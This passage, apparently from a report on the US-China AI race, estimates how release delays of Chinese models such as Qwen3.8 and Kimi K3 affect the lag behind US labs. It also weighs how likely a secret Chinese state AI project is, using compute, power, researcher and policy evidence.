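Alibaba had announced Qwen3.8 by 20 July without publishing benchmark results or weights (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*). On 3 August it opened the service to developers and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). The weights came out nine days later. That delay matters for the gap between open and closed models, but not for the gap between China and the United States, because people could already use the model. The same goes for the 11 days Moonshot took to publish Kimi K3's weights and the 13 days it took for K3.1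 Pro's.

A public lag of seven months becomes an internal lag of eight and a half months if the US delay is two months and the Chinese delay is two weeks. This estimate is weak because both delays are minimums and the Chinese one is based on a single example. The true difference between the delays could be larger, smaller or negative.

Still, the internal lag has probably been somewhat longer than the public one. American labs have had more reasons to delay releases, including longer safety tests and, this autumn, deliberate pauses. Chinese labs have needed attention and customers, so they have had good reason to release a strong model as soon as it was ready. That may be changing, as DeepSeek's new policy would delay its strongest models the most, because those need the most analysis and approval.

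### Could there be a hidden Chinese project?

All of this assumes that the best Chinese models belong to well-known companies. The Chinese government could in principle be building a stronger one in secret. How likely that is depends on how large the project would have to be.

A project to overtake the American labs would need a lot of computing power. A site as large as Colossus 2 would use about 40% of China's AI compute, by the estimates in the chapter on chips. Rented data centres abroad would be a poor place for secret work, so the project would have to take most of its chips from inside China, where companies are already short of them. It would also need many of the country's best engineers and hundreds of megawatts of power and cooling, which would be visible in satellite images.

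A smaller project would be much easier to hide. One with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would use only about 4% of the national total, and estimates of that total can be wrong by a factor of two. The government could put the chips in an ordinary cloud data centre, and nobody could tell from above what they were used for. But the project would have only slightly more computing power than Huawei has at Horinger, so it would be more likely to match the known Chinese labs than to beat the American ones.

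The people involved would also leave traces. Researchers who regularly publish would stop, and their names would disappear from their companies' technical reports. DeepSeek's 31 most regular authors are well enough known that someone would probably notice if ten of them disappeared together. The travel limits make this evidence less clear, since a researcher may now miss a foreign conference simply because of them.

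Analysts who read Chinese sources mostly describe a government with other priorities. Luong finds that it wants AI used throughout the economy more than a single breakthrough model, although she leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adopted it because it lacks chips. ChinaTalk calls the government "fundamentally hardware-pilled", meaning it believes in chips and data centres, and would be very surprised to see it spend billions on supporting open models. That judgement concerns open models rather than secret ones, but the government has barely begun to fund the country's best labs, so it is not obvious that it is secretly running a better one.

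Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is more cautious about where policy is heading. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke takes a similar view of the October draft in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026). She argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

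The government almost certainly has some AI systems that outsiders haven't seen. The October draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence and core government work. Officials would hardly write such a rule unless they had these systems or expected to soon. But a ministry can make one without its own frontier lab, by downloading DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights and training them further on secret data. The result might be very good at military planning but no better than the public version at anything else.

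| What might be hidden | How likely it is | Best evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Company models that are weeks or months from release | Almost certain | Early announcements, research results |
| Government versions of known models | Very likely | Purchasing notices, export rules |
| A separate state project level with the known Chinese labs | Possible but unlikely | Missing researchers, unexplained chip purchases |
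| A separate state project ahead of the American labs | Very unlikely | Huge new data centres, severe chip shortages elsewhere |

These likelihoods are rough judgements, since no public source measures them. The government could also tell an existing lab to stop releasing its best models, which would be easier than starting a project from nothing. The lab already has the staff, chips and buildings, so satellite images would show nothing new. The main sign would be that a company kept hiring and buying chips but released its next model late or not at all. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Tencent's next model are both late already, but the chip shortage is a much simpler explanation. For the first few months, outsiders could hardly tell whether a lab was unable to finish a model or wasn't allowed to release it.
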